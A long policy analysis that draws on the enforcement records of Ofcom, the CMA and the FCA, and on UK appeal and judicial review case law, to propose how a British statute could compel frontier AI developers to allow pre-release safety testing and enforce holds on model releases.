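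Other providers complied before Ofcom made a final decision. Youngtek stopped breaking the age-check rule in September 2025, the month Ofcom began investigating it, and Ofcom fined it eight months later. Kick Online introduced suitable checks after receiving Ofcom's provisional decision. The threat of a penalty can therefore get a company to comply much sooner than the penalty itself, at least when the company wants to keep its British visitors and can do so by installing a standard product.

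Ofcom had difficulty establishing who provided some sites. Nine days before it fined 8579 LLC, Ofcom noticed that four of the company's sites now named a different provider, Reply Buzzer, in their terms of service. Ofcom had to open a new investigation, and Reply Buzzer also ignored an information notice. Ofcom fined the provider of Fapello £630,000 without ever identifying it, according to *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine* (Howse, 2026).

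A frontier developer could hardly hide its identity, but it could move a model to another company in its group. An access notice should therefore bind any company that takes over the model, so that the regulator does not have to start again.

### X and Grok

In early January 2026, there were widespread reports of people using Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X, to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. At the time, it expected a provisional decision to take a few months, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

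Ofcom had still not issued one by 2 December. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information". It found that unverified users could sometimes open pornography that X had supposedly restricted to adults. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case, without deciding whether X had broken those rules, to concentrate on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year.

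The Act allowed Ofcom to examine Grok's use on X but not the production of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because it does not cover that kind of image generation (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Grok's developer nonetheless stopped British users of the app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Ofcom may deserve some credit, but regulators in other countries were also investigating.

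X separately promised Ofcom in May that it would review users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking illegal material down. A developer's promise to give access for testing could fail in the same way if it covered only the timing.

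X is the most useful comparison for a frontier developer because it is large, has expensive lawyers and is connected to a company that builds frontier models. Unlike 4chan, it gave Ofcom information and changed its service. But the case has lasted 324 days without even a provisional finding, and the leading model in Epoch AI's index would typically change six times in that period.

### Cheap refusals and unused court orders

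At least 12 of the 15 providers Ofcom has fined had failed to answer an information notice properly. This suggests that Ofcom can request information and threaten a penalty, but cannot force an answer, when the recipient is abroad and does not care about its standing with the regulator.

The fines for not answering a notice have also been fairly small. None of those published exceeds £100,000, and most are between £20,000 and £50,000. AVS was fined 20 times as much for its age checks as for failing to answer. A company that expects its answer to prove a much more expensive breach would save money by not answering. Ofcom may be able to tolerate this because it can visit a website and see whether it has age checks. AISI cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an AI statute should set one of its largest fines for refusing access.

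As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have obtained a court order for business disruption measures, such as blocking a site. According to Griffiths, Ofcom cannot get an order over an unpaid fine alone and has to show that the company is still breaching its duties. A site can therefore avoid an order by blocking British visitors, leave its fine unpaid and reopen to them later. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one.

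Requiring a continuing breach would be a serious flaw in an AI regime. If the hypothetical developer released its model during a 15-day hold, its breach would arguably end when the hold expired, and the regulator could no longer ask for an order. The statute should let a court act on a past breach if the model remains untested.

Griffiths also suggested giving Ofcom its own power to order a provider to take urgent interim action, because going to court is slow. This would be similar to the AI prohibition notice proposed earlier.

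### The criticism that Ofcom is slow

By June 2026 Ofcom had imposed almost £5.5 million in fines but could confirm payment only from Itai Tech. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom to review its enforcement process urgently and said it needed to do more. She agreed that 4chan appeared to be laughing at the regulator. Byrne instead blamed Parliament for giving Ofcom an "impossible task".

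Ofcom's main reply is that it wants safer services more than money from fines, which goes to the Treasury. Dawes pointed to the nine fined companies that had made changes or left the UK. More than half of the 100 most popular pornography services in Britain had introduced age checks by December 2025, according to Ofcom, and most of them were never fined. Ofcom also gets providers to make changes through letters and meetings. When it told 11 providers that their risk assessments needed more work, all of them sent revised versions or further information.

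Ofcom also has a procedural defence, because the Act requires it to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a full opportunity to respond before imposing a penalty.

The first reply is reasonably convincing for pornography sites, but less so for online harm in general. Ofcom's own research found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months after the child safety duties took effect (Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*). The period is short and ended before most of the fines, so this does not show that enforcement failed, but it does show that counting compliant companies is a poor substitute for measuring harm.

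The procedural defence explains some of the delay in the X case, but it does not justify taking six months to fine a company £20,000 for ignoring a simple notice. An AI statute could provide a shorter procedure for missed deadlines, giving the developer perhaps five working days to respond, and keep the full process for disputes about safety.

### How far the record applies to frontier developers

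Most of the companies Ofcom has fined were small, and several ignored it completely. Frontier developers are few, rich and in regular contact with the government, so collecting fines from them would probably be easier than Ofcom's low collection rate suggests. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and to have British assets that bailiffs can seize if they do not. That is plausible, but Ofcom does not appear to have tested it by fining a large platform under the Act.

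A rich company is also better able to challenge Ofcom in court. Meta, X and TikTok challenged one set of Ofcom's information notices in the High Court and lost on 30 October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A developer may also have far more to lose by complying than a pornography site does, because a bad test result could delay a worldwide launch by weeks, while an age check drives away some visitors.

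A company's withdrawal from the UK would also have different consequences under an AI testing regime. When a pornography site blocks British visitors, children in Britain are safer, and Ofcom can reasonably count that as a success. If a frontier developer blocked British users to avoid a test, AISI would know nothing about the model, and people abroad could still misuse it to harm Britain.

Two newer investigations may provide better evidence. In September 2026 Ofcom began investigating Aylo, the much larger company behind Pornhub, over its age checks. Ofcom is also examining whether a major platform properly assessed the risks of a feature that makes content disappear after viewing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026). This second case is close to pre-deployment testing because the platform had to assess the risks before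 launch, but Ofcom started investigating only after users had the feature.

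## The enforcement records of the CMA and the FCA

Many of the companies Ofcom has fined could ignore it without serious consequences. Most companies that deal with the CMA and the FCA want to keep doing business in Britain, as a frontier developer with British customers probably would. The CMA has spent almost two years writing rules for two of the world's most powerful companies. The FCA supervises financial firms continuously and can restrict a firm's activities with immediate effect.

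### Designations and the first rules

The CMA opened its first investigation under the digital markets regime, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, three days before the legal deadline, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. Its investigations of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms (their operating systems, app stores and browsers) ran from 23 January to 22 October, the last day allowed, according to the CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* and *Google’s mobile platform*. By June 2026 the CMA had also begun investigating Microsoft.

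The CMA spent much of the time gathering evidence and consulting. In the search case, it invited written comments, sent information notices, and met publishers, advertisers and specialist search companies. It published a proposed decision in June, took comments for four weeks and gave Google a chance to argue its case in person. The mobile investigations took just as long, even though the CMA found that at least 90% of British mobile devices ran on Apple's or Google's platform, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple and Google pledge to improve app fairness*.

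The table shows the rules the CMA has since imposed on the two companies or proposed for them, and the voluntary commitments it has accepted instead.

| Measure | Company | First consultation | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' control over AI use of their content | Google | 28 January 2026 | Requirement imposed on 3 June 2026 |
| Fair ranking of search results | Google | 28 January 2026 | Requirement imposed on 17 June 2026 |
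| Letting users move their search data to other services | Google | 28 January 2026 | Requirement announced in June 2026 |
| Users' choice of search service | Google | 28 January 2026 | Consultation on a revised proposal closed on 9 October 2026 |
| Fair review and ranking of apps | Apple and Google | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary commitments finalised on 1 April 2026 |
| Letting apps send users elsewhere to pay | Apple and Google | 30 June 2026 | Responses published in August 2026 |
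| Access to the iPhone's contactless chip | Apple | 20 October 2026 | Proposal |

The first requirement came almost eight months after the designation and nearly 17 months after the investigation began. It lets news organisations and other publishers keep their content out of the AI features in Google's search results. Google must also attribute their content clearly and tell them how users engage with it, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA gave Google nine months to comply fully, although it expected important changes sooner. The requirement may not take full effect until March 2027, more than two years after the investigation began.

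The wording has at least proved broad enough to cover a change in the product. In May 2026, after the consultation had closed, Google announced that it would build AI much further into search. The CMA could apply the requirement to the new version because the wording calls for "effective controls" for publishers rather than a particular button. The CMA also improved the requirement by extending it to fine-tuning in response to the consultation. An AI regulator would need similarly broad wording, because a developer could easily replace its model while officials were still drafting.

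Some of the delay was avoidable. The CMA hoped to impose the first requirements around the time it designated the companies, but by early 2026 it was months behind, according to Mondaq's *The CMA's SMS Investigations Into Apple And Google*. The publisher requirement took 18 weeks from consultation to decision. If the CMA had started that consultation alongside its proposed designation in June 2025, as the DMCC Act allows, it might have finished by the end of October, seven months earlier than it did. But its staff would have had to draft the rules while investigating whether Google qualified, and a small AI regulator might not have enough people to do both.

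The CMA's pages on the publisher and fair ranking requirements list no breach investigation, which is unsurprising while Google still has time to comply with the publisher requirement. Nobody yet knows whether the CMA could finish such an investigation in the six months the Act allows, or how large a fine it would impose.

The same Act lets the CMA fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court first. Its consumer-law case against Euro Car Parks moved much faster than the designations, partly because the CMA did not have to assess anyone's market power or consult an industry. A developer's refusal to hand over a model would be more like the Euro Car Parks case than Google's designation.

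### Has growth policy softened the CMA?

The CMA took a quicker route with app stores. Apple and Google promised to review and rank apps fairly and not to misuse the data they collect from app developers. Apple also promised to give fair consideration to developers' requests for access to iPhone features. The CMA published the offers in February 2026, got some improvements after hearing from other companies, and finalised them seven weeks later.

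These promises are weaker than Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments. *The UK digital markets regime in action*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that they sit outside the Act's procedures for accepting commitments. If Apple broke one, the CMA would first have to impose a conduct requirement and then wait for Apple to break that. The CMA said it would expect to impose the requirement "swiftly", but in the search case the consultation and decision alone took 18 weeks.

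Mondaq's *The United Kingdom Competition And Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* reports that critics called the arrangement too lenient, and that the CMA had already retreated in 2025 from earlier proposals to allow rival app stores on Apple and Google phones. There were reasons to suspect political pressure. In January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. That autumn the law firm Steptoe wrote in *CMA completes its initial designations in mobile ecosystems and search* that the government's drive to cut red tape and attract American investment made the regime's future uncertain.

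The CMA defends voluntary commitments by saying they bring faster results. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, called them a practical way to address the CMA's concerns and promised further measures. The CMA also treats growth as a reason to intervene. It justified its work on the iPhone's contactless chip partly by citing the strength of Britain's financial technology companies, and its work on app payments partly by citing the government's industrial strategy.

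The CMA imposed requirements on Google in June, so it had not given up on binding rules. The critics have a better case on mobile platforms, where it had imposed none by 20 November, almost 22 months after it started investigating. It is hard to say how much of this was due to growth policy, because workload, fear of a dispute with Washington and a preference for quick results could all have had the same effect.

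An AI regulator would face similar pressure, because ministers want investment from the companies it would regulate. Parliament could protect the regulator by putting the basic duties, such as access for testing, in the Act. The regulator could still negotiate over details, but it could not accept an unenforceable promise in place of a legal duty.

### How often the FCA imposes restrictions

The FCA rarely has to use its quickest powers. According to its *Enforcement data*, it took action on its own initiative 13 times in the year to March 2026, and 12 of those actions included requirements on a firm. Over the same period, it agreed 321 voluntary requirements, 34 undertakings and 14 voluntary directions under money laundering rules, or about 28 agreements for every action it took on its own initiative.

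The threat of compulsion probably explains many of these agreements, although the figures cannot show how many firms would have cooperated anyway. The FCA acted on its own initiative 25 times in 2023/24 and 10 times the next year, according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement data 2024/2025 unpacked*. Voluntary outcomes involving its enforcement staff rose over the same two years. Firms may have learned to agree earlier, or the FCA may have become more reluctant to compel them. Simon Morris, a financial regulation lawyer quoted by GRIP, favours a version of the first explanation. He thinks the FCA now prioritises preventing problems through supervision over disciplining firms afterwards.

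The FCA can act without a firm's agreement and hear its objections afterwards. It stopped BeAccount, an electronic money company, from providing payment services and told it to return customers' funds. The FCA doubted that the company could prevent criminals from using its business, but did not have to prove that any had done so. BeAccount did not challenge the decision, and only three firms made written objections to own-initiative measures that year.

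The FCA's measures against BeAccount are very close to what an AI regulator would need if AISI found a dangerous capability in a model already on sale. However, BeAccount is far smaller than a developer with £40 billion in revenue. The published totals do not show how often the FCA has imposed such measures on a major bank, where a mistake would affect far more people and the bank could afford to contest them for a long time.

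### Skilled person reports in practice

The FCA commissioned 31 skilled person reports in 2025/26 and another eight between April and June 2026. The 19 completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The hypothetical developer takes in that much in just over half an hour, so it could not plausibly object to paying, and a small regulator could get expert help at the developer's expense.

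In one of the FCA's case studies, an expert reported weaknesses in a firm's customer checks, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. The firm then agreed to take no new clients while it improved its controls, and the FCA published the restriction on its public register. The FCA does not name the firm, so outsiders cannot check how well this worked, but the combination of a report and a restriction would suit AI. If an expert found that a developer could not reliably detect when its agents attacked outside systems, the developer could agree not to sell the agents to new customers until it had fixed its monitoring.

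The FCA let the firm choose the expert, subject to approval, in 26 of the 31 cases. This is reasonable in finance, where 11 companies carried out the year's reviews and others could have competed for them. An AI regulator should normally choose the expert itself, given the risk of conflicts of interest.

Only one of the 31 reports fell mainly under technology and information management. The FCA's experience therefore shows that paying for outside experts can work as a routine tool, but it does not show that enough experts exist to examine frontier models.

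### How long FCA investigations take

Investigations are much slower than restrictions. The FCA closed 36 enforcement operations in 2025/26. Seven had lasted less than two years, and 15 had lasted more than five. These durations include time in court, and a criminal case can stay open after a conviction while the FCA recovers the money. Sixteen of the 36 operations ended with no further action.

FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 lasted 42 months on average, according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report*. A 42-month investigation that ended in March 2026 would have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

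The FCA seems to be getting faster. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations produced a public outcome within 16 months. In March 2026, two-thirds of the cases still under investigation were less than two years old, compared with about half in March 2025. Part of that change may be because the FCA opened 33 operations in the latest year, up from 23, and new cases raise the share that are less than two years old.

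The FCA can restrict a firm while still investigating it, so its long investigations do less harm than they otherwise would. An AI regulator could likewise accept a two-year inquiry into whether a developer had lied, provided it could restrict the model in the meantime.

### A small regulator and a handful of developers

The CMA's digital markets regime needs more than 100 staff, according to the Mondaq article on the app store commitments, and hundreds of interested parties took part in its designation work. A technical regulator with a few dozen lawyers and investigators could not run a similar process for each developer. This is another reason to start from a common minimum in the Act and tailor requirements in only a few cases. The regulator would have fewer people to consult, though, because a testing requirement would not directly affect thousands of publishers or app makers.

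Continuous supervision should be easier for an AI regulator because there are so few frontier developers. The FCA gives a dedicated team only to the firms that could have the greatest effect on consumers and markets, and it supervises most others in groups of similar firms. An AI regulator could give every frontier developer its own team, which would get to know the company the way nuclear inspectors know their sites.

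Such a team would also need information from inside the company. The FCA received 1,369 whistleblowing disclosures in 2025/26 and says that more than 40% led to direct action. An AI regulator would receive far fewer, but it could learn more from one well-placed engineer's report than from a month of outside testing.

The FCA's main advantage is that financial firms need permission to operate, which is harder to copy. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes authorisation, supervision and enforcement as one joined-up system. The FCA cancelled the authorisation of 1,264 firms in 2025/26, and a firm can lose its authorisation for failing to submit a return or pay a fee. Frontier developers need no such permission. Unless Parliament introduced licensing, the regulator would have to rely on powers to delay a release or restrict a model, and developers would need to believe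 that it would use them.

An AI regulator might find it difficult to use its powers with only a handful of developers to oversee. When the FCA stops one payments company from operating, customers can usually go to another. Restricting an AI model that banks and hospitals relied on could disrupt their services, and the developer might stop cooperating with AISI. The regulator would therefore be wise to use its powers early on small, clear breaches, such as a missed deadline for access, so that developers did not conclude that it would never use them.

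## Appeals and judicial review

An AI regulator that used its powers early would probably soon face a legal challenge, because frontier developers can afford excellent lawyers and have reason to contest a delayed release. The wording of the Act would largely determine how closely a judge examined the regulator's reasons and whether the developer had to comply while the case was pending.

### Where each decision goes

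British statutes use both judicial review, which tests only whether a decision was lawful, rational and fair, and merits appeals, in which a tribunal can replace the decision. Some statutes use judicial review for some of a regulator's decisions and merits appeals for others.

| Decision | Who hears the challenge | Standard | Effect during the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom information notice | High Court | Judicial review | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |
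| Ofcom finding of a breach, with any fine | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review principles | No automatic suspension |
| Ofcom decision to put a service in a stricter category | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review principles | Extra duties wait until the appeal ends |
| CMA digital markets decision | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review principles | Stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it |
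| CMA digital markets fine | Competition Appeal Tribunal | The tribunal can reconsider the fine | The company does not have to pay yet |
| FCA requirement imposed on a firm | Upper Tribunal | Full reconsideration of the evidence | Can apply immediately unless the tribunal suspends it |
| FCA fine | Upper Tribunal | Full reconsideration | The firm does not have to pay yet |
| National security order | High Court | Judicial review | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |

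Under section 168 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, appeals against Ofcom's main enforcement decisions go to the Upper Tribunal, which can quash a decision and return it to Ofcom with directions but cannot make a new one. Section 168 does not cover information notices, so companies have to challenge those in the High Court, as Meta, X and TikTok did without success in October 2026. Under similar rules, an AI developer could challenge an access notice in the High Court, lose, ignore the notice and then appeal the fine to the Upper Tribunal. An AI statute should send both disputes to the same court or tribunal.

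Challenging Ofcom in the Upper Tribunal is fairly cheap for a large company. According to Pinsent Masons, a provider that loses will not generally have to pay Ofcom's costs, because a proposal to change that rule did not go ahead.

Section 103 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* applies judicial review principles to most of the CMA's digital markets decisions. By contrast, Green and colleagues point out that a company can appeal on the merits if the CMA finds it has abused a dominant position. The 2024 Act makes an exception for fines, which the tribunal can cancel or reduce.

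The FCA faces the most thorough review. The Upper Tribunal can consider evidence the FCA never saw, and in disciplinary cases it decides the appropriate penalty itself. If it disagrees with a requirement the FCA has imposed on a firm's business, it normally sends the matter back to the FCA with its findings.

### Whether the developer must obey in the meantime

Unless the statute says otherwise, a regulator's decision takes effect while the company challenges it. The company can ask for interim relief, a temporary order that suspends the decision until the full hearing. In judicial review, the judge usually asks first whether the claim raises a serious issue, and then whether suspending the decision would do more harm than leaving it in force. The public interest in letting a regulator do its job counts heavily at the second stage.

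Appeals usually suspend fines but not other regulatory decisions. For example, an appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal automatically suspends a CMA decision only if it concerns a penalty, according to the tribunal's *About the Tribunal*. Suspending a fine is fair because the company may turn out to owe nothing, but it gives a developer another reason to delay. Parliament could reduce this incentive by charging interest at a commercial rate from the date of the regulator's decision.

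Automatically suspending a hold on a release when the developer appeals would be a mistake, because the developer would appeal immediately and release the model. Automatic suspension is tolerable when a service appeals Ofcom's decision about its category, because the service remains subject to the Online Safety Act's basic duties.

The rules for financial cases are a better precedent. The Upper Tribunal can suspend an FCA decision only if it is satisfied that doing so would not prejudice the markets or the people the decision is meant to protect. An AI statute could similarly require a developer to show that releasing its model before its appeal is heard would not endanger the public.

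### How judges treat predictions and technical evidence

A hold on a model would be based on a prediction, and probably on an incomplete set of tests. British judges have been fairly tolerant of regulators in that position.

After buying Giphy, Facebook asked the CMA to exempt most of Facebook's business from the order that kept the two companies separate. The CMA would not decide until Facebook had explained how its businesses were connected to Giphy. Facebook refused to answer and went to the tribunal. It argued that the order covered more than 50,000 employees worldwide, and that the CMA needed only to make sure it could still force a sale of Giphy.

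The Court of Appeal dismissed Facebook's appeal in *Facebook v. CMA* (2021). The Enterprise Act lets the CMA prevent action that "might" prejudice its investigation, and the court held that "might" sets a low threshold. The CMA has to act before it has much information, so its order was meant to preserve the status quo while it found out more. The court also accepted that the CMA has considerable freedom to decide what information it needs.

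This is encouraging for a short testing hold, which is also meant to preserve the position while officials investigate. An AI statute should use the word "might" too. But the ruling does not mean a hold can be as wide as the regulator likes. The tribunal had thought Facebook appeared to have good grounds for calling the order unnecessarily wide, and the Court of Appeal blamed the dispute on Facebook's refusal to cooperate. A developer that answered every question and still could not get a reasonable exemption would have a much better case than Facebook did.

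Regulators are more vulnerable on procedure. When Facebook challenged the later order to sell Giphy, the tribunal rejected every ground except part of a procedural one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Judgment issued in Facebook's (Meta) appeal of CMA's order to sell Giphy*. The CMA had withheld relevant information that belonged to another company. It had to reconsider its decision and ordered the sale again a few months later. A delay of a few months would matter little to the owner of an image library, but a regulator could not practically keep a model on hold for that long.

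The LetterOne case deals most directly with technical expertise. In December 2022 the business secretary ordered LetterOne, an investment group whose ultimate owners included sanctioned Russian businessmen, to sell Upp, a British broadband start-up. LetterOne accepted that its ownership created a national security risk but argued that audits and limits on its access to Upp would have been enough.

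LetterOne also argued that the court should not defer to the officials handling the case because they knew nothing about how an owner might exploit a broadband network. The High Court rejected this argument in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024) because the officials had consulted people who did know. Two specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre, with 40 years' experience between them, had reviewed the proposed restrictions and concluded that they would not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". An AI regulator made up mostly of lawyers could rely on AISI in the same way, provided AISI's experts put their conclusions and reasons in writing.

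The judge also deferred because the business secretary had made the decision personally, after three other secretaries of state had made their own assessments, and voters could hold these ministers responsible. That reason would be harder to apply to an independent regulator, which lacks this kind of legitimacy. Requiring a minister to sign each hold might therefore make the hold easier to defend in court, but it would also give developers and the American government someone to lobby.

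In 2025, Wikimedia, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged regulations that could put Wikipedia in the strictest category under the Online Safety Act. A service falls into this category if it has more than 34 million monthly British users and uses an algorithm that affects which user content people see. The threshold drops to seven million if users can also share content with each other.

Ofcom had recommended these thresholds on the basis that such features spread content quickly and widely. It had not studied how the features worked on each service, and officials warned ministers that the evidence was limited. They advised against narrowing the rules without more research, and one minister agreed "reluctantly". That research would have caused a long delay and might have required powers Ofcom did not yet have.

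Wikimedia lost its High Court challenge in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (2025). The judge accepted that the idea of content going viral does not obviously apply to Wikipedia, but found that the Secretary of State had understood the limits of Ofcom's advice. The judge also warned that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, according to JURIST's *UK court dismisses challenge to anticipated government categorization of Wikipedia* (2025).

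The case suggests that a regulator can act on general evidence if it is honest about the gaps. AISI's results would usually be more specific than Ofcom's, because they would come from testing the model itself. The regulator should still record what AISI did not have time to test and why it thought a hold was justified anyway. A report that left out AISI's doubts would be easier to challenge if they emerged in court.

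While investigating car manufacturers over the recycling of old vehicles, the CMA demanded documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen, which challenged its power to do so. In February 2023 they persuaded a judge that the Competition Act did not give the CMA this power. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision within a year, partly because companies could otherwise avoid an investigation by keeping their documents abroad. Clearer wording in the Act would have spared the CMA months of argument.

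### A ten-day hold in court

Suppose AISI reports on day 17 that the developer's model can guide a novice through a dangerous chemical process. On day 20 the regulator extends the hold by ten working days, to day 30. The developer says AISI's test was unrealistic and applies to the High Court on day 21. It would have several possible grounds.

| Ground | What the developer might argue | What the regulator would need |
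|---|---|---|
| Outside the statute | The danger is not one that the Act lists, or the time limit has already expired | The definition it applied, and a record of when AISI got suitable access |
| Irrationality | No reasonable regulator could rely on this test | Prompts, scores, repeated runs and AISI's explanation of the test's limits |
| Unfair procedure | The developer had no real chance to answer the finding | The summary it sent, the developer's reply and its written response |
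| Property rights | Blocking chemistry questions would have been enough | Evidence that AISI had tried the block, or reasons why there was no time to |

None of these grounds would get a full hearing before day 30. LetterOne's High Court hearing came almost 19 months after the order to sell Upp. Facebook's case was much faster, but it still took eight and a half months between the application to the tribunal and the Court of Appeal's ruling. Even an expedited case would probably take weeks.

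The interim relief hearing would therefore largely settle the dispute. If the judge refused to suspend the hold, it would expire before the trial. If the judge suspended it, the developer would release the model, and a later win for the regulator would not undo any harm. Judges tend to look more closely at the strength of the case when a temporary order would effectively settle it, so the regulator would need its evidence ready on the day it extended the hold.

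Two more weeks' delay would cost the developer about £8 million in British revenue. It could reasonably argue that it might never recover the money, since English courts do not usually award damages merely because a public decision was unlawful. But £8 million is small for a company that earns £40 billion a year, and the chemistry result could mean deaths. The judge would probably leave the hold in place if AISI's evidence looked competent.

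A developer would find it difficult to win on irrationality. Even if its experts showed that AISI had chosen one of several defensible tests, that would not make the choice irrational. They would do better to show an obvious error, such as a score from the wrong version of the model. The hashes and saved versions that the draft access notice requires would help both sides to settle quickly which version was tested.

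The judge would be less deferential about procedure. In LetterOne, the High Court said that a court decides for itself whether a procedure was fair, but the company must show that it was unfair, not just that it could have been better. People who will be seriously affected by a decision are often entitled to know the gist of the case against them in time to answer it. The government does not have to enter "a never-ending dialogue" or hand over every internal document.

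For a technical finding, the gist should include the dangerous ability, the version AISI tested, the type of test, the score and the number of attempts. The regulator could send this on day 17, allow two working days for a reply and decide on day 20. The developer would not have time to repeat every experiment, but it could point out a misconfigured model or offer a better filter. The court would normally have to refuse a remedy for a minor procedural mistake by the regulator if the outcome would very probably have been the same without it.

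The property argument comes from the Human Rights Act 1998, which protects companies as well as individuals. The court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. The third question would be the hardest for the regulator to answer, because a developer can often block one kind of request without withdrawing the whole model. According to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*, a court must assess proportionality for itself but give "special weight" to the judgment of a specialist decision-maker.

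LetterOne had invested £143.7 million in Upp and sold it for less. It argued that the government should compensate it for having to sell below fair market value. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the order to sell had deprived LetterOne of its property, but still rejected the claim. LetterOne had been able to choose the buyer, within limits, and keep the proceeds.

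A developer subject to a hold would have a weaker claim, because it would keep its model and could sell it two weeks later. A court would probably treat the hold as a control on how the developer used its property. The state does not normally have to pay compensation for such a control, even when it causes serious losses.

The law on compensation could still change. The Supreme Court heard LetterOne's appeal on 10 November 2026, according to its case page for *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026), and does not appear to have given judgment by early December. A win for LetterOne would matter more for a permanent ban on a model than for a ten-day hold.

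Freedom of expression is another possible ground, since people use AI models to find and publish information. According to Baker McKenzie, the court in the Wikimedia case said that a decision that significantly impaired the charity's ability to operate would probably breach that right unless the government could justify it. A short, targeted hold should be much easier to justify than a long suspension of a service that millions of people already use.

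### Closed hearings for classified tests

AISI might not be able to show the developer everything. A set of questions about nerve agents could help someone make such a weapon, and the choice of questions might reveal what the intelligence agencies know about a particular group.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the High Court hear evidence whose disclosure would damage national security without the claimant or their lawyers in the room. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the claimant's interests. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the claimant without permission. The judge may write a closed judgment as well as a public one.

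The High Court used this procedure in LetterOne. The government gave the company summaries of secret documents but at first presented some of them as the originals. Another judge criticised this, and government lawyers had to correct the impression. The judge also asked for a public account of the National Cyber Security Centre's role, which became important evidence at the trial. An AI regulator should prepare an honest public summary when it makes its decision and has to tell the developer the gist.

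Refusing to disclose a summary until a court requires it carries some risk. In a 2013 case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have consulted the bank before imposing restrictions. One reason was that the Treasury was later able to disclose the gist of its secret evidence in court. In LetterOne, the judge did not accept that the government must always disclose as much before a decision as it does in litigation. Even so, if AISI could safely tell the developer that its model had answered 18 of 20 dangerous questions, it would be foolish to withhold this until the hearing.

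In an AI case, special advocates might not know whether an answer that AISI had marked as dangerous would work in a laboratory, or whether the model had copied it from a textbook. The developer's own scientists could be the people best able to judge. Parliament should let special advocates consult an independent expert with security clearance, and the court could keep a short list of such experts to avoid having to find and vet one during a ten-day hold.

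The 2013 Act's closed procedure applies in the High Court and the courts above it, but not in the Competition Appeal Tribunal or the Upper Tribunal. Those tribunals can limit access to confidential documents, often to a small group of outside lawyers and experts. That may be adequate for trade secrets but not for weapons research. If Parliament chose a specialist tribunal for AI cases, it would also have to give that tribunal a closed procedure.

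### Should developers get a merits appeal?

The best argument for merits appeals is that AI testing is new and AISI will sometimes be wrong. Judicial review might leave a mistaken finding in place because a reasonable tester could have made it. A tribunal with technical members could hear from both sides' experts, examine the test and correct the mistake. A small regulator that deals repeatedly with the same few companies may also become too attached to its own view of them.

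The case for a full appeal is particularly strong for fines. Under human rights law, a company should generally have access to a court that can fully reconsider a punishment as severe as a £4 billion fine. Fines are also less urgent, because the developer has already broken the rule.

Opponents of merits appeals worry about delay. The tribunal decided Royal Mail's appeal 15 months after Ofcom fined the company. Developers could afford more experts than the regulator, and an appeal might become a second, more expensive round of testing. The regulator might also avoid using its powers against anyone likely to appeal.

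Judicial review does not remove that last problem. In February 2025 a minister said that Ofcom's online safety codes had to be "proofed against judicial review" (Figueiredo, 2025, *Online Safety Act is 'proofed against judicial review,' UK minister says*). The narrower standard may not discourage companies from suing, either. Lawyers at an event reported by Baker McKenzie thought that some challenges would depend on what the Act means, which a court decides for itself, and that the commercial stakes could justify a case with uncertain prospects.

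An appeal defeats an urgent power when it suspends that power, whatever standard the tribunal applies. A merits appeal need not have this effect. The FCA, for example, can impose a requirement immediately even though the Upper Tribunal can later reconsider all the evidence. The standard would hardly matter for a ten-day hold, which would end before a merits appeal or a judicial review could be heard.

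Parliament could let developers challenge access notices and short holds through judicial review, with the notice or hold staying in force unless a judge suspended it. The court should hear any request for interim relief within three working days, so that a developer with a good case does not lose because the hearing came too late. Developers should be able to appeal on the merits against large fines and against restrictions lasting more than a few weeks. A restriction would stay in force during the appeal, but the developer would not have to pay a fine until the appeal ended.

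On its own, this arrangement would let a regulator impose several short holds in a row without ever facing a merits appeal. The limit of one extension for each version of a model would prevent this, as long as the regulator could not call a trivial update a new version. An American developer could try suing the regulator in the US instead, but 4chan's failed lawsuit against Ofcom suggests that this would be difficult.
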